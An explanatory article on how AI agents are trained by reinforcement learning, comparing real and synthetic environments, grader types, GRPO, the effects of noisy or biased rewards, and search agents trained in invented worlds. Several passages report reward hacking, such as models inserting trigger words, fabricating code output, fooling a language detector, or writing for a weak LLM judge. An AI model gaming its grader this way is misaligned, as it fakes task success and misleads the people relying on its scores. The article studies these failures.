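# Real-World Data, Synthetic Data and Reward Design in the Training of AI Agents

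## Real data, synthetic data and rewards: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. It runs commands, searches documents, clicks through websites or changes records in a database, then receives the result and produces its next step. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training environment is the setting for these attempts, including the tools, tasks and grader.

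Developers can build an environment from real or synthetic data. Real data are tasks, records, users or events that arose outside training for some other purpose, such as a programmer's bug report or an election result. Synthetic data come from rules, programs or language models that developers run for training. The choice limits how developers can score the agent's work. When a program inserts a bug into working code, the original code serves as an answer. A real bug report may have several good fixes, and a request to make a memo clearer has no answer key.

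### How the training loop works

In supervised fine-tuning, an older and simpler method, a model imitates a fixed record of good work. That record is too limited for agents. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) points out that it shows one course of action and none of the consequences of the others, so an agent that mistypes a command on its third step has no example of how to recover. *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) says such datasets are also costly to build and lack realism, and describes the alternative as a loop of task generation, execution and feedback.

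Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, describe a software repair environment that contains a copy of a code repository with some failing tests. The task is an instruction to fix the fault. The model opens files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits the code until it stops or reaches a set limit. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader then runs the tests and returns a reward, such as 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

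The training program restores the starting state and has the model try again several times. The attempts differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Finally, the program applies an update, a small change to the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) that makes the steps in better rollouts more probable and the steps in worse ones less so.

In practice, one update covers many tasks. In a large run described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks per update with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 attempts. The attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger of its two models. Producing rollouts accounted for 43.8 percent of the cost, updating the model for 43.5 percent, and grading for the rest.

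### GRPO, and why some tasks teach nothing

A model can learn from full marks on a task it nearly always fails, but not from full marks on a task it always solves. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, an estimate of what the model would ordinarily get. Proximal Policy Optimization, long the standard algorithm, uses a second network to estimate this baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and uses the average reward of several rollouts of the same task as the baseline. In the words of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others."

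For each rollout GRPO computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 rollouts out of 16 pass. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, is about 0.43. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the update.

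If all 16 rollouts pass, every reward equals the average, so the top of the fraction is zero for every rollout and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all 16 fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups and likens them to a student whose attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, which leaves nothing to compare. The developer still had to run 16 long rollouts. A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to sample more tasks than the update needs, discard the silent groups, and continue until the batch is full. Xiaomi filters its groups in the same way.

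How often a task gives no training signal depends on the model as much as on the task. For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate *p*, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Zhang concludes that tasks the current model gets right about half the time are the most worth training on. A model that solves a task one time in fifty will fail all 16 rollouts about 72 percent of the time, and those rollouts are wasted.

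The rule applies to methods that score rollouts against one another, because a method that scores each rollout against a fixed standard can still produce an update when every rollout in a group gets the same score. Whether the rule applies also depends on how finely the grader scores. For example, Xiaomi uses another grader to compare solutions that have all passed the tests, and gives the better ones more credit.

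A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. The AI company Reflection defines difficulty this way in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and warns that a task can look hard only because its instructions leave out context, its time limit is too strict, or the agent cannot reach a website. Developers can only sort real tasks by the difficulty they already have, but a generator can produce harder or easier ones if its designer knows what makes a task hard.

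### The four parts of an environment

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state. For instance, a shopping agent sees one web page and has to infer the rest of the site from the pages it has visited.

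A coarser division is more useful for comparing real and synthetic data. It divides an environment into a world that the agent acts on, a task, a grader and sometimes a user. The user is listed separately because users can act as well as talk. In Zhang's example, a support agent asks a customer to restart a phone, and then both the agent and the customer are changing the same world.

Each part can independently be real or synthetic. In SWE-smith, a system that Zhang describes, the world is a real code repository, the task is a bug that a program or language model introduced, and the grader is the repository's existing tests. Reflection creates a larger synthetic task from real code. An agent removes a whole feature from a working repository, and the model must rebuild it and pass hidden tests. Xiaomi also uses the opposite mixture, in which the tasks are real development requests from its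 employees and agents wrote the tests afterwards.

The gpu-train-debug environment in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is at the synthetic extreme. One program generates broken configurations and log excerpts for AI training jobs, and another recomputes the right diagnosis. Xiaomi's security tasks are near the real end. They use existing software projects and flaws that people have confirmed, and the agent must construct an input that triggers the flaw.

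| Environment | World | Task | User | Grader | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Real repository | Invented bug | None | The repository's existing tests | Zhang |
| Removed features | Real repository, minus a feature | Invented assignment | None | Hidden tests written for the task | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Office work | Real or generated files, imitation software | Written by an agent | None | Code checks and a language model | *MiMo-V2.6* |
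| Retail returns | Generated order database | Generated return request | Simulated | Final database state, plus checks on policy and communication | Zhang |
| Security flaws | Real software | Real, confirmed flaw | None | Match against the original crash report | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Faulty training jobs | Generated settings and logs | Generated fault | None | Program that recomputes the answer | *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* |

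The choice even extends to the harness, the program that carries text between the model and its tools. Xiaomi trained with several stripped-down harnesses of its own instead of the commercial ones that people use. Commercial harnesses include safeguards and long instructions, but the reward does not measure whether the model respects them, so training does not teach it to.

### Three kinds of grader

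A grader can be a fixed check, a language model or a person. A fixed check compares the result with something settled in advance, such as an answer, a test suite, the correct final state of a database or a recorded outcome. Its score is called a verifiable reward. In *The Training Grounds*, Lee (2026) prefers fixed checks where possible because they are faster, cheaper and more consistent than grading by a model. However, they require a goal that a program can recognise, and much useful work has no such goal.

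For open-ended work, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the agent's work and scores it, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). Many environments combine a judge with fixed checks. Xiaomi breaks each office task into yes-or-no items, using code to check database values and file formats and a language model to judge the open-ended content. It then runs the same item through the judge several times, and through different judges, because disagreement is a sign that the item is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scoring is sound, since several judges can make the same mistake. Xiaomi rejected LLM judges for its security tasks because they gave the same submission different verdicts on different runs.

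People can recognise quality that no rubric captures, but they are too slow to score every rollout during training. At five minutes per rollout, a single update on Xiaomi's scale would take about 2,100 hours of reading. Human judgment is therefore usually used indirectly. Raters score a sample and a second model learns to predict their scores, experts write the rubric that a judge applies, or a company infers approval from what its users do with the agent's work.

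### Delay and error

A reward is "verifiable" if a fixed procedure computes it. Such a reward can still arrive late or be wrong, though people often use the term as if it ruled out both.

Forecasting shows how rewards differ in timing. If an agent gives a 70 percent probability that a bill will pass by June, a one-line formula can score the forecast, but only once June has come, so the reward is verifiable but delayed. A language model could judge the same forecast within seconds, but its judgment might be worthless. Rewards can also be delayed within a rollout. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it gets a single score, and that score does not show which call was the mistake. Lee describes systems that reward each turn separately, so that training can penalise one bad search query without penalising the turns around it.

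In security work, a reward can be immediate and mechanical but still wrong. One established check runs the agent's input on two versions of a program, from before and after the developers' repair, and accepts the input if only the older version crashes. If the repair was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and the check rejects it. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result. Xiaomi replaced this check with one that compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original report.

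Software tests can also produce false positives and false negatives. In a false positive, the test passes work that misses part of the request. In a false negative, it rejects a sound solution because it differs from the one the test's author had in mind. To find both kinds of error, Xiaomi has one agent attempt each task four times and a second agent use the specification to judge whether the tests graded those attempts fairly.

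Errors in a reward can be random or systematic. No strategy can exploit random error, called noise, but an agent can learn to exploit systematic error, called bias. Exploiting bias is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls for tasks with "zero noise in their rewards", but it counts tasks that an agent can cheat as noisy, so in the terms used here it also calls for zero bias.

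### The dispute over real and synthetic data

The argument for real data is that it contains difficulties nobody would think to invent. Working codebases hold years of odd decisions. Customers leave out important details or want refunds that the shop's policy forbids, so the agent has to weigh one goal against another. Lee argues that agents trained only on tasks with known answers never learn to reason under ambiguity, and that agents trained only in clean, predictable settings fail in use. This is more a practitioner's judgment than a measured result. Developers can also imitate some of these difficulties. One team that Lee mentions deliberately makes 5 to 10 percent of tool calls fail.

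One reason to use synthetic data is that hand-built tasks are scarce. Zhang counts a few dozen to a few hundred tasks in hand-built agent benchmarks, far too few for reinforcement learning, which uses up tasks quickly. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), which trains search agents in fictional worlds built entirely from rules, claims that with its method another task costs nothing, answers can be checked exactly, and the material never goes out of date. Generated records also don't expose real customers' information. Designers can control what the tasks contain, too. The makers of gpu-train-debug, for example, could include trap tasks in which the most alarming line in the log is irrelevant. Lee cites a system that generates environments for about $4 each, while Barber and Denain put a commissioned task at roughly $200 to $2,000. The two products are not equivalent, but the price gap is wide enough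 to explain the appeal of synthetic data.

Li and colleagues describe the main drawbacks of real and synthetic environments. Learning in real settings is expensive and sometimes dangerous. It also raises privacy problems, and nobody can rerun the same situation exactly. Their example is a self-driving system that learns on public roads. Synthetic environments contain factual errors and broken logic, from which agents learn habits that don't work elsewhere. They also simplify the problem, repeat a limited set of templates, and model real users, delays and changing interfaces poorly.

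The objection to real data applies mostly to live settings. An agent can repeatedly break a real repository frozen at a past date without putting anyone at risk, although old customer records would still raise the privacy problem. The objection about errors applies best to worlds that language models generate. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) finds that defects in raw generated websites cause many failed attempts, so the agent loses marks for failures it could not have avoided. *PhantomEnvironments* builds its worlds without language models partly for this reason.

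Rules alone do not make a simulated environment realistic. Li and colleagues distinguish correctness from fidelity. An environment is correct if it runs properly and rewards the right result, and it has fidelity if it behaves like the setting it represents. Running the environment can expose a missing button or an impossible task, but somebody has to compare it with the real setting to discover, for example, that real customers never talk like the simulated one.

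The practical measure is transfer, which means improvement on tasks unlike those in training. In particular, this includes the sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in reality. Zhang warns that scores on tasks close to the training set are easy to inflate, so the comparison needs tasks that people wrote independently and that the agent has never trained on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes it a fixed rule that a benchmark used for evaluation cannot also be used for training. This creates a difficulty for advocates of real data, because the best collections of real tasks are often the ones everybody wants to keep for testing.

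## What noise does to learning: game-playing agents and faulty graders

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) found that agents often did better in noisy versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after training in quiet versions than after training in noisy ones. The experiments test one argument for real data, which is that an agent should practise in the messy conditions it will face. Simple games suit such a test because a researcher can add a known amount of noise and change nothing else. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes faster indoors, out of the wind.

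### Practising in a quiet game

These experiments added noise to how the games moved and kept the scoring exact. Each game has a transition function, which gives the probability of every next position after a given move. In ordinary Pac-Man, the player's moves always work, while the ghosts wander at random. The researchers listed every position the game could reach, calculated the transition probabilities, added a random number to each and rescaled the results to sum to 1. The program drew new random numbers before each game from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise ones. The noise made it possible for the game to break its ordinary rules, for example by letting a ghost jump across the board.

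The team compared two agents on the same noisy game, one trained in that game and the other trained in the original game without the noise. Both kept a table with an estimated value for each move in each position and updated it by one of two standard rules, Q-learning or SARSA. In Pac-Man they earned 20 points for a food pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and lost 1 point per time step and 200 for being caught. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the team averaged the results of 500 agents.

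The experiments covered 60 variants of the three games, and in many of them the agent trained in the quiet game did better. On one Pac-Man board, it did better at both noise levels, under both learning rules and with both methods of making the agents explore. The effect also appeared when the researchers changed the games in ways a player would recognise, such as giving the ghosts a preferred direction. In Pong, where they changed how the computer's paddle moved, the advantage was smaller.

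There were exceptions, such as another Pac-Man board with randomly moving ghosts, where the agent trained in the quiet game did worse than the one trained in the noisy game. To find out why, the team compared which combinations of position and move each agent had tried during training. When both had tried nearly the same combinations, the agent trained in the quiet game tended to do as well or better. The agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better when many combinations had been tried by only one of them. In MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025), Bono compares this to a player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

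The difference in exploration is fairly loosely correlated with the gap in reward. Bono and colleagues report correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. Under the paper's own definitions, these positive values would contradict its other comparisons, so one definition is probably reversed.

With unlimited practice, Q-learning should find a very good strategy for whatever game it trains on, so the effect is best read as a finding about how much an agent learns from a limited number of games. It weakens the rule that training must copy the conditions of use, at least for small games and simple agents like these. It is not evidence about faulty scores, because these agents always received the right score for what happened.

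### Random errors in the grader

Language-model agents often have the opposite problem, in which the world behaves properly and the score is wrong. Suppose a strategy produces a correct rollout with probability *p*. The grader accepts a wrong rollout with probability *a* and rejects a correct one with probability *b*, and nothing else about the rollout affects these chances. An accepted rollout earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Correct rollouts then add *p*(1 − *b*) to the average reward and wrong ones add (1 − *p*)*a*, so

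expected reward = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

This is a straight line in *p* with slope 1 − *a* − *b*, so if two strategies succeed at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, their expected rewards differ by (1 − *a* − *b*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂). The better strategy still earns more on average if *a* + *b* is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, both strategies earn the same on average, and if it is above 1, the worse strategy earns more.

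In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same slope from a mathematical model of GRPO and call it *J*. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, on Python tasks while a program flipped correct verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. In their model, noise with a positive *J* changes how fast the agent learns but not the level of performance it eventually reaches.

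Learning from a noisy grader takes more rollouts. Suppose two strategies succeed 30 and 40 percent of the time. With error rates of *a* = *b* = 0.1, their average rewards are 0.34 and 0.42, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. The number of rollouts needed to tell them apart grows with the variance of the rewards divided by the square of the gap, so it is about 1.6 times as many as with a perfect grader. With *a* = *b* = 0.25 it is about 4.3 times as many, and with *a* = *b* = 0.4 about 28 times. Rad and colleagues give a smaller increase for *a* = *b* = 0.25, roughly twice as many training steps, because their calculation follows the average update and leaves out the random variation in which rollouts the model produces.

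Random acceptance also affects silent groups, which GRPO would otherwise ignore. When all 16 rollouts are wrong, a grader that accepts one wrong rollout in ten will accept at least one of them about 81 percent of the time. If it accepts exactly one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone correct answer would. Over many tasks these updates have no consistent direction, but each one adds noise to training. A hurried user's careless rating, or an unlikely event that makes a sound forecast look wrong, introduces similar chance error.

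### How much random error is harmless

Researchers who have tested this on language models disagree about the answer. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with 40 percent of the rewards flipped, so the slope was only 0.2. The model's accuracy still rose from 5 to 72 percent, compared with 75 percent when the rewards were correct.

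Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found less tolerance for noise in a coding task. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and measured the share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. With correct rewards, the average was 89.0 percent. Error rates up to 20 percent lowered it by less than 1 percentage point and a rate of 30 percent lowered it by about 2, but at 40 percent it dropped substantially. These are averages over a few runs. At 20 percent noise, the statistical uncertainty ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than measured.

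Their errors were random over time, because the program drew new ones whenever a problem came up again, so no mistake lasted long enough for the model to learn it. Within a group of rollouts, however, the errors were not independent. In the main experiment, a single draw decided whether to reverse every test result for every attempt at a problem. Under GRPO, a full reversal changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *e*, the average advantage is the true one multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, the slope the formula gives when *a* and *b* both equal *e*.

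Plesner and colleagues also tried finer-grained errors at the same 10 percent rate:

| What the program reversed | Final score, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| Every result for every attempt at a problem | 0.883 |
| One test's results, across all attempts | 0.881 |
| All the results of a single attempt | 0.863 |
| Individual results, each separately | 0.852 |

The last two kinds of error can scramble the order of attempts within a group, and they did more damage. Each finer-grained setting had only two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. It also means that "20 percent noise" may be much milder in one experiment than in another.

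The formula is compatible with both groups' results at 40 percent noise. A slope of 0.2 is still positive, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but how much the model improves before training stops depends on the task, the model and the length of the run. Whether a noise level is harmless also depends on the measure. At 40 percent noise, the share of problems that Plesner's model solved in one attempt fell to 0.756, from about 0.81 with correct rewards, while the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts did not fall.

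### Improvement from coin tosses

If the grader tosses a coin, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the slope is zero and there should be nothing to learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes an exception. Training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

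Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gain largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model.

Another explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one training update can change the probability of each word, may strengthen habits a model already has, whatever the rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments with training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens,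 and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

Researchers have not settled which explanation is right. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. A gain on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a noisy grader taught the model anything.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

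The errors so far came from a program that made new mistakes each time. A mistake in an answer key persists, so the same correct answer is marked wrong every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of error in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and reached a much harsher conclusion.

Zhu and Kang began with a mathematics dataset that Rulin Shao and colleagues had built in 2025 from a model's wrong answers. Shao's team had reported large gains from training on it. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but written in an unexpected form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4 percent of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

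Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on these, scored 8.5 to 10 percent lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. With 10 percent of the answers wrong, it scored about 1.5 percent lower, and the gap grew as the proportion rose. Zhu and Kang found no proportion of wrong answers that was harmless. They also tried five modified training algorithms with half the answers wrong, and none came close to closing the gap.

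Applying the formula to a single question helps to explain why a fixed error is worse. When the key is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer, so *b* is 1 and the slope is −*a*, which can't be positive however good the rest of the dataset is. If the key contains a mistake that the model often makes, *a* is large and training reinforces the mistake. That happened here because the wrong answers came from the same base model, and its average reward was 149 percent higher when training with them than when training on the correct data.

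The formula does less well on another of their tests, which replaced the answers with random numbers. A model would hardly ever match these, so *a* is close to zero and the formula predicts very little change, but the model ended up worse than before training. This may be partly because GRPO gives a very large advantage to a single chance match.

Zhu and Kang then studied human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected examples. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower when trained on the originals. This is the most direct evidence here about real data. It also shows that the word "noise" can mislead, because an annotator's mistake may look random across a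 whole dataset but is a permanent bias for the question it affects.

### Errors that an agent can exploit

A wrong answer key affects one question, but other errors reward the same trick on every question. With the earlier grader, where *a* = *b* = 0.1, an honest strategy that succeeds 30 percent of the time earns an average reward of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. Suppose a certain phrase makes the grader accept 60 percent of rollouts, whether or not they are right. Using that phrase earns 0.6 without solving anything, and the honest strategy would have to succeed more than 62.5 percent of the time to beat it.

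A check of the grader before training would probably miss this. If the trick appears in one rollout in a hundred and its answers are always wrong, the measured rate of false acceptance rises only from 10 to about 10.7 percent. Once training begins, the trick spreads and the rate climbs towards 60 percent. Extra rollouts reduce random error, but they make this problem worse by giving the training program a clearer signal that the trick increases reward.

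In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly. With a correct grader, the models' success rate rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent. Moderate random errors in grading delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final success rate.

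The researchers then made the grader accept any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and mostly kept calculating properly, but their accuracy levelled off lower than it had with a correct grader. Once every rollout contains the word, every rollout earns 1, and comparing rollouts within a group no longer gives a training signal. When the word was "python", the models wrote something resembling Python code and then made up its output, because they could not run it. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and one response to the sum above gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

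Both words fooled the grader in the same way, but they were associated with different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-word triggers and found that training tended to collapse if responses containing a common trigger were worse than average from the start, while accuracy usually just levelled off if they were better than average. The grader's total number of errors was a poor predictor of the outcome. For example, a grader that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low caused a plateau. A grader that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes but led to a worse result, probably because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

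False rejections were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One grader rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the sums. The OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. A grader that rejects every answer on some topic would still prevent any learning on that topic, because a model could not get its answers accepted by changing their style.

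Using a correct grader on one training step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had levelled off, while the collapsing runs needed it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger but also learned to calculate.

These were artificial errors in a simple task. In a more natural case, Plesner and colleagues used language models to judge whether the Python programs would pass their tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when it was trained on real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. We would expect this if the model was learning to write programs that the judge scored highly rather than programs that passed the tests, but a single run with each judge can't prove it.

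### Errors in the simulator

An agent can also receive the right score for events that would not have happened in reality. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much damage this can do. Suppose that an agent takes *H* steps and then receives one score between 0 and 1. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. *V*(π) is the average score of that policy in the real setting, and *V̂*(π) is its average score in the simulator. The two settings have the same starting point and score the same run in the same way. The last symbol, ε, is the largest one-step error. For any situation and action, the simulator's probability for any set of next situations is within ε of the true one. Then

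|*V*(π) − *V̂*(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*H* ≤ *H*ε

One can imagine running the simulator and reality side by side, paired so that they agree on each step with probability at least 1 − ε. They then agree on all *H* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*H*. The scores can differ only if the two runs differ at some step, and then by at most 1.

With a 1 percent chance of error at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one wrong step is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, so the simulated score could be off by as much as 0.4. If the agent can instead earn up to 1 on every step, the limit on the error in its score becomes ε*H*(*H* − 1)/2, where ε is the error per step and *H* is the number of steps. Doubling the length of a task therefore roughly quadruples the limit.

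This is a worst case, and many wrong steps do no harm. But ε is the largest error in any situation. A simulator that is wrong 1 percent of the time on recorded data may be wrong far more often in situations that nobody recorded, and training will lead an agent into those situations if the simulator predicts high reward there.

Dyna-style methods are a test of this kind of training. They learn a simulator from the agent's own experience, use it to generate more experience, and train the agent on both. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied a popular example called MBPO. Without the generated experience, MBPO is an ordinary algorithm called SAC, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the synthetic data.

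The generated experience helped on six simulated robot tasks from the OpenAI Gym suite but generally hurt on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. On six of those 15, the agent never became better than one acting at random. The two suites use the same physics engine and contain similar tasks. MBPO had about a thousand citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that reported testing it on the DeepMind suite.

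The researchers generated only one step at a time, so the build-up of errors described by the lemma did not cause the failure. A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), traced much of it to a bias in the learned simulator. On a task in which a humanoid robot has to stand up, the simulator predicted rewards near zero even when the real ones were well above zero, and generating more experience would have repeated this error. One network was learning to predict both the robot's next position and the reward, and because the two differed in scale, training gave too little weight to the reward.

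The authors put the two quantities on the same scale and had the network predict the next position directly, instead of the change from the last one. With these repairs, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed before. Both exceptions involved a one-legged hopping robot. In their earlier paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had replaced the learned simulator with a perfect one, and MBPO still did worse than SAC on the hopping tasks.

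## Search agents trained on Wikipedia and in invented worlds

A search agent answers a question by querying a search tool, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. Such agents allow a fairly direct comparison of real and synthetic data, because questions about real and invented people can both have short, checkable answers. A developer can therefore replace the real data the agent searches with synthetic data and keep the reward almost the same.

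### Real questions and remembered answers

Several later studies follow the method that Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used in *Search-R1* to train on real data. Their agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer questions from Natural Questions, which people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, which crowd workers wrote to require two articles. When the model writes a query, a program adds the three best-matching passages to its text, and the model continues until it gives an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. During updates, the training program ignores the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 percent on seven benchmarks with this rule and 34.3 percent without it.

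The reward is the same whether the agent finds the answer by searching or recalls it from memory. Jin and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions without a search tool, and its average accuracy was 27.6 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the off-the-shelf model answering directly. Better reasoning and tidier answers probably account for part of the gain, but the model still had to recall every fact. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a benchmark of two-step questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with search scored 27.3 percent, barely above the 26.8 percent for one trained without it.

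Benchmarks built on public facts have the same weakness. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark designed so that models would need the reference texts. Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26 percent on it without any documents. A rising score on such a benchmark could come from better searching or from training on more of the internet.

### A world made by rules

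*PhantomEnvironments* trains agents on invented facts, which they can't already remember. A program creates 1,000 fictional people in 100 family trees, makes some of them friends, and gives each a date of birth, a job and a hobby. It then fills in templates to produce one short wiki-style article per person. The agent can search only these articles. A grammar generates questions by chaining together up to seven relationships, each called a hop. For every question, the program also writes a query that finds all the correct answers, using Prolog, a programming language for logical rules.

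Take the question "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" Suppose that Alice's article names Ben as her only parent, and that Ben has two friends, Dora and Evan. Dora's sister is Fay and Evan's is Gia, so the Prolog query returns both Fay and Gia. The agent starts with only the question. It has to find Alice's article, then Ben's, then those of both friends. Its reward is an F1 score:

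F1 = 2 × correct names given ÷ (names given + correct names in total)

Naming only Fay earns 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.67. Naming both sisters earns 1, and adding a wrong third name lowers the reward to 0.8.

Even with exact answers, the designers had to look for bias. They removed "how many" questions as too easy to reward-hack, presumably because a small number is often a good guess. They also changed how the program builds its chains. The original version always started from one end, so people with few friends or relatives were the answer too often, and an agent could have learned to favour them.

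### Invented worlds against real questions

The researchers, most of them at Cornell University, trained four small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini) in each kind of world. The invented-world runs used about 55,000 generated questions, and the Wikipedia runs used 55,000 questions drawn at random from the Search-R1 collection, with the 2018 Wikipedia to search. Both used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, the same search method, three passages per query and up to ten turns. Each model saw each question once, and the researchers ran every setting twice with different random seeds. The F1 reward becomes an exact match when a question has one correct answer, so the reward for the real questions was either 1 or 0.

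The two training sets differed in two ways besides whether their facts were real. The real questions took one or two hops, while the invented ones took up to seven. Invented questions with several answers could also earn partial credit, which leaves fewer groups without a training signal than a pass-or-fail reward does. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of fictional facts.

Training in invented worlds improved every model on all six benchmarks. The smaller Qwen model rose from 40.1 to 60.9 on HotpotQA, and Llama rose from 6.8 to 23.4 on FRAMES, whose questions can take up to 15 hops through Wikipedia articles from 2023. These scores are also F1s, measuring word overlap with the reference answer. The models had trained only on template articles about invented people, so whatever they learned about searching carried over to ordinary prose.

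Agents trained on real questions still did better on the three benchmarks that use the 2018 Wikipedia. The smaller Qwen model averaged 56.7 after training on real questions and 52.2 after training on invented ones, and the other three models also scored higher after real questions. Shared facts may not be the only reason. The agents trained on real questions had also practised the style of the test, because HotpotQA, one of the three benchmarks, supplied training questions, and 2WikiMultihopQA builds on HotpotQA.

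The other three benchmarks draw on newer sources. They are FRAMES and two versions of the benchmark that Gu and colleagues built, one about real people and places and one with the same facts under invented names. Detailed scores from one of the two training runs show where each kind of data helped the Qwen models:

| Benchmark | 3B, real questions | 3B, invented worlds | 7B, real questions | 7B, invented worlds |
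|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.9 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.5 | 56.0 | 71.0 | 65.0 |
| MuSiQue | 41.4 | 41.0 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 37.6 | 35.9 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 25.1 | 34.8 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
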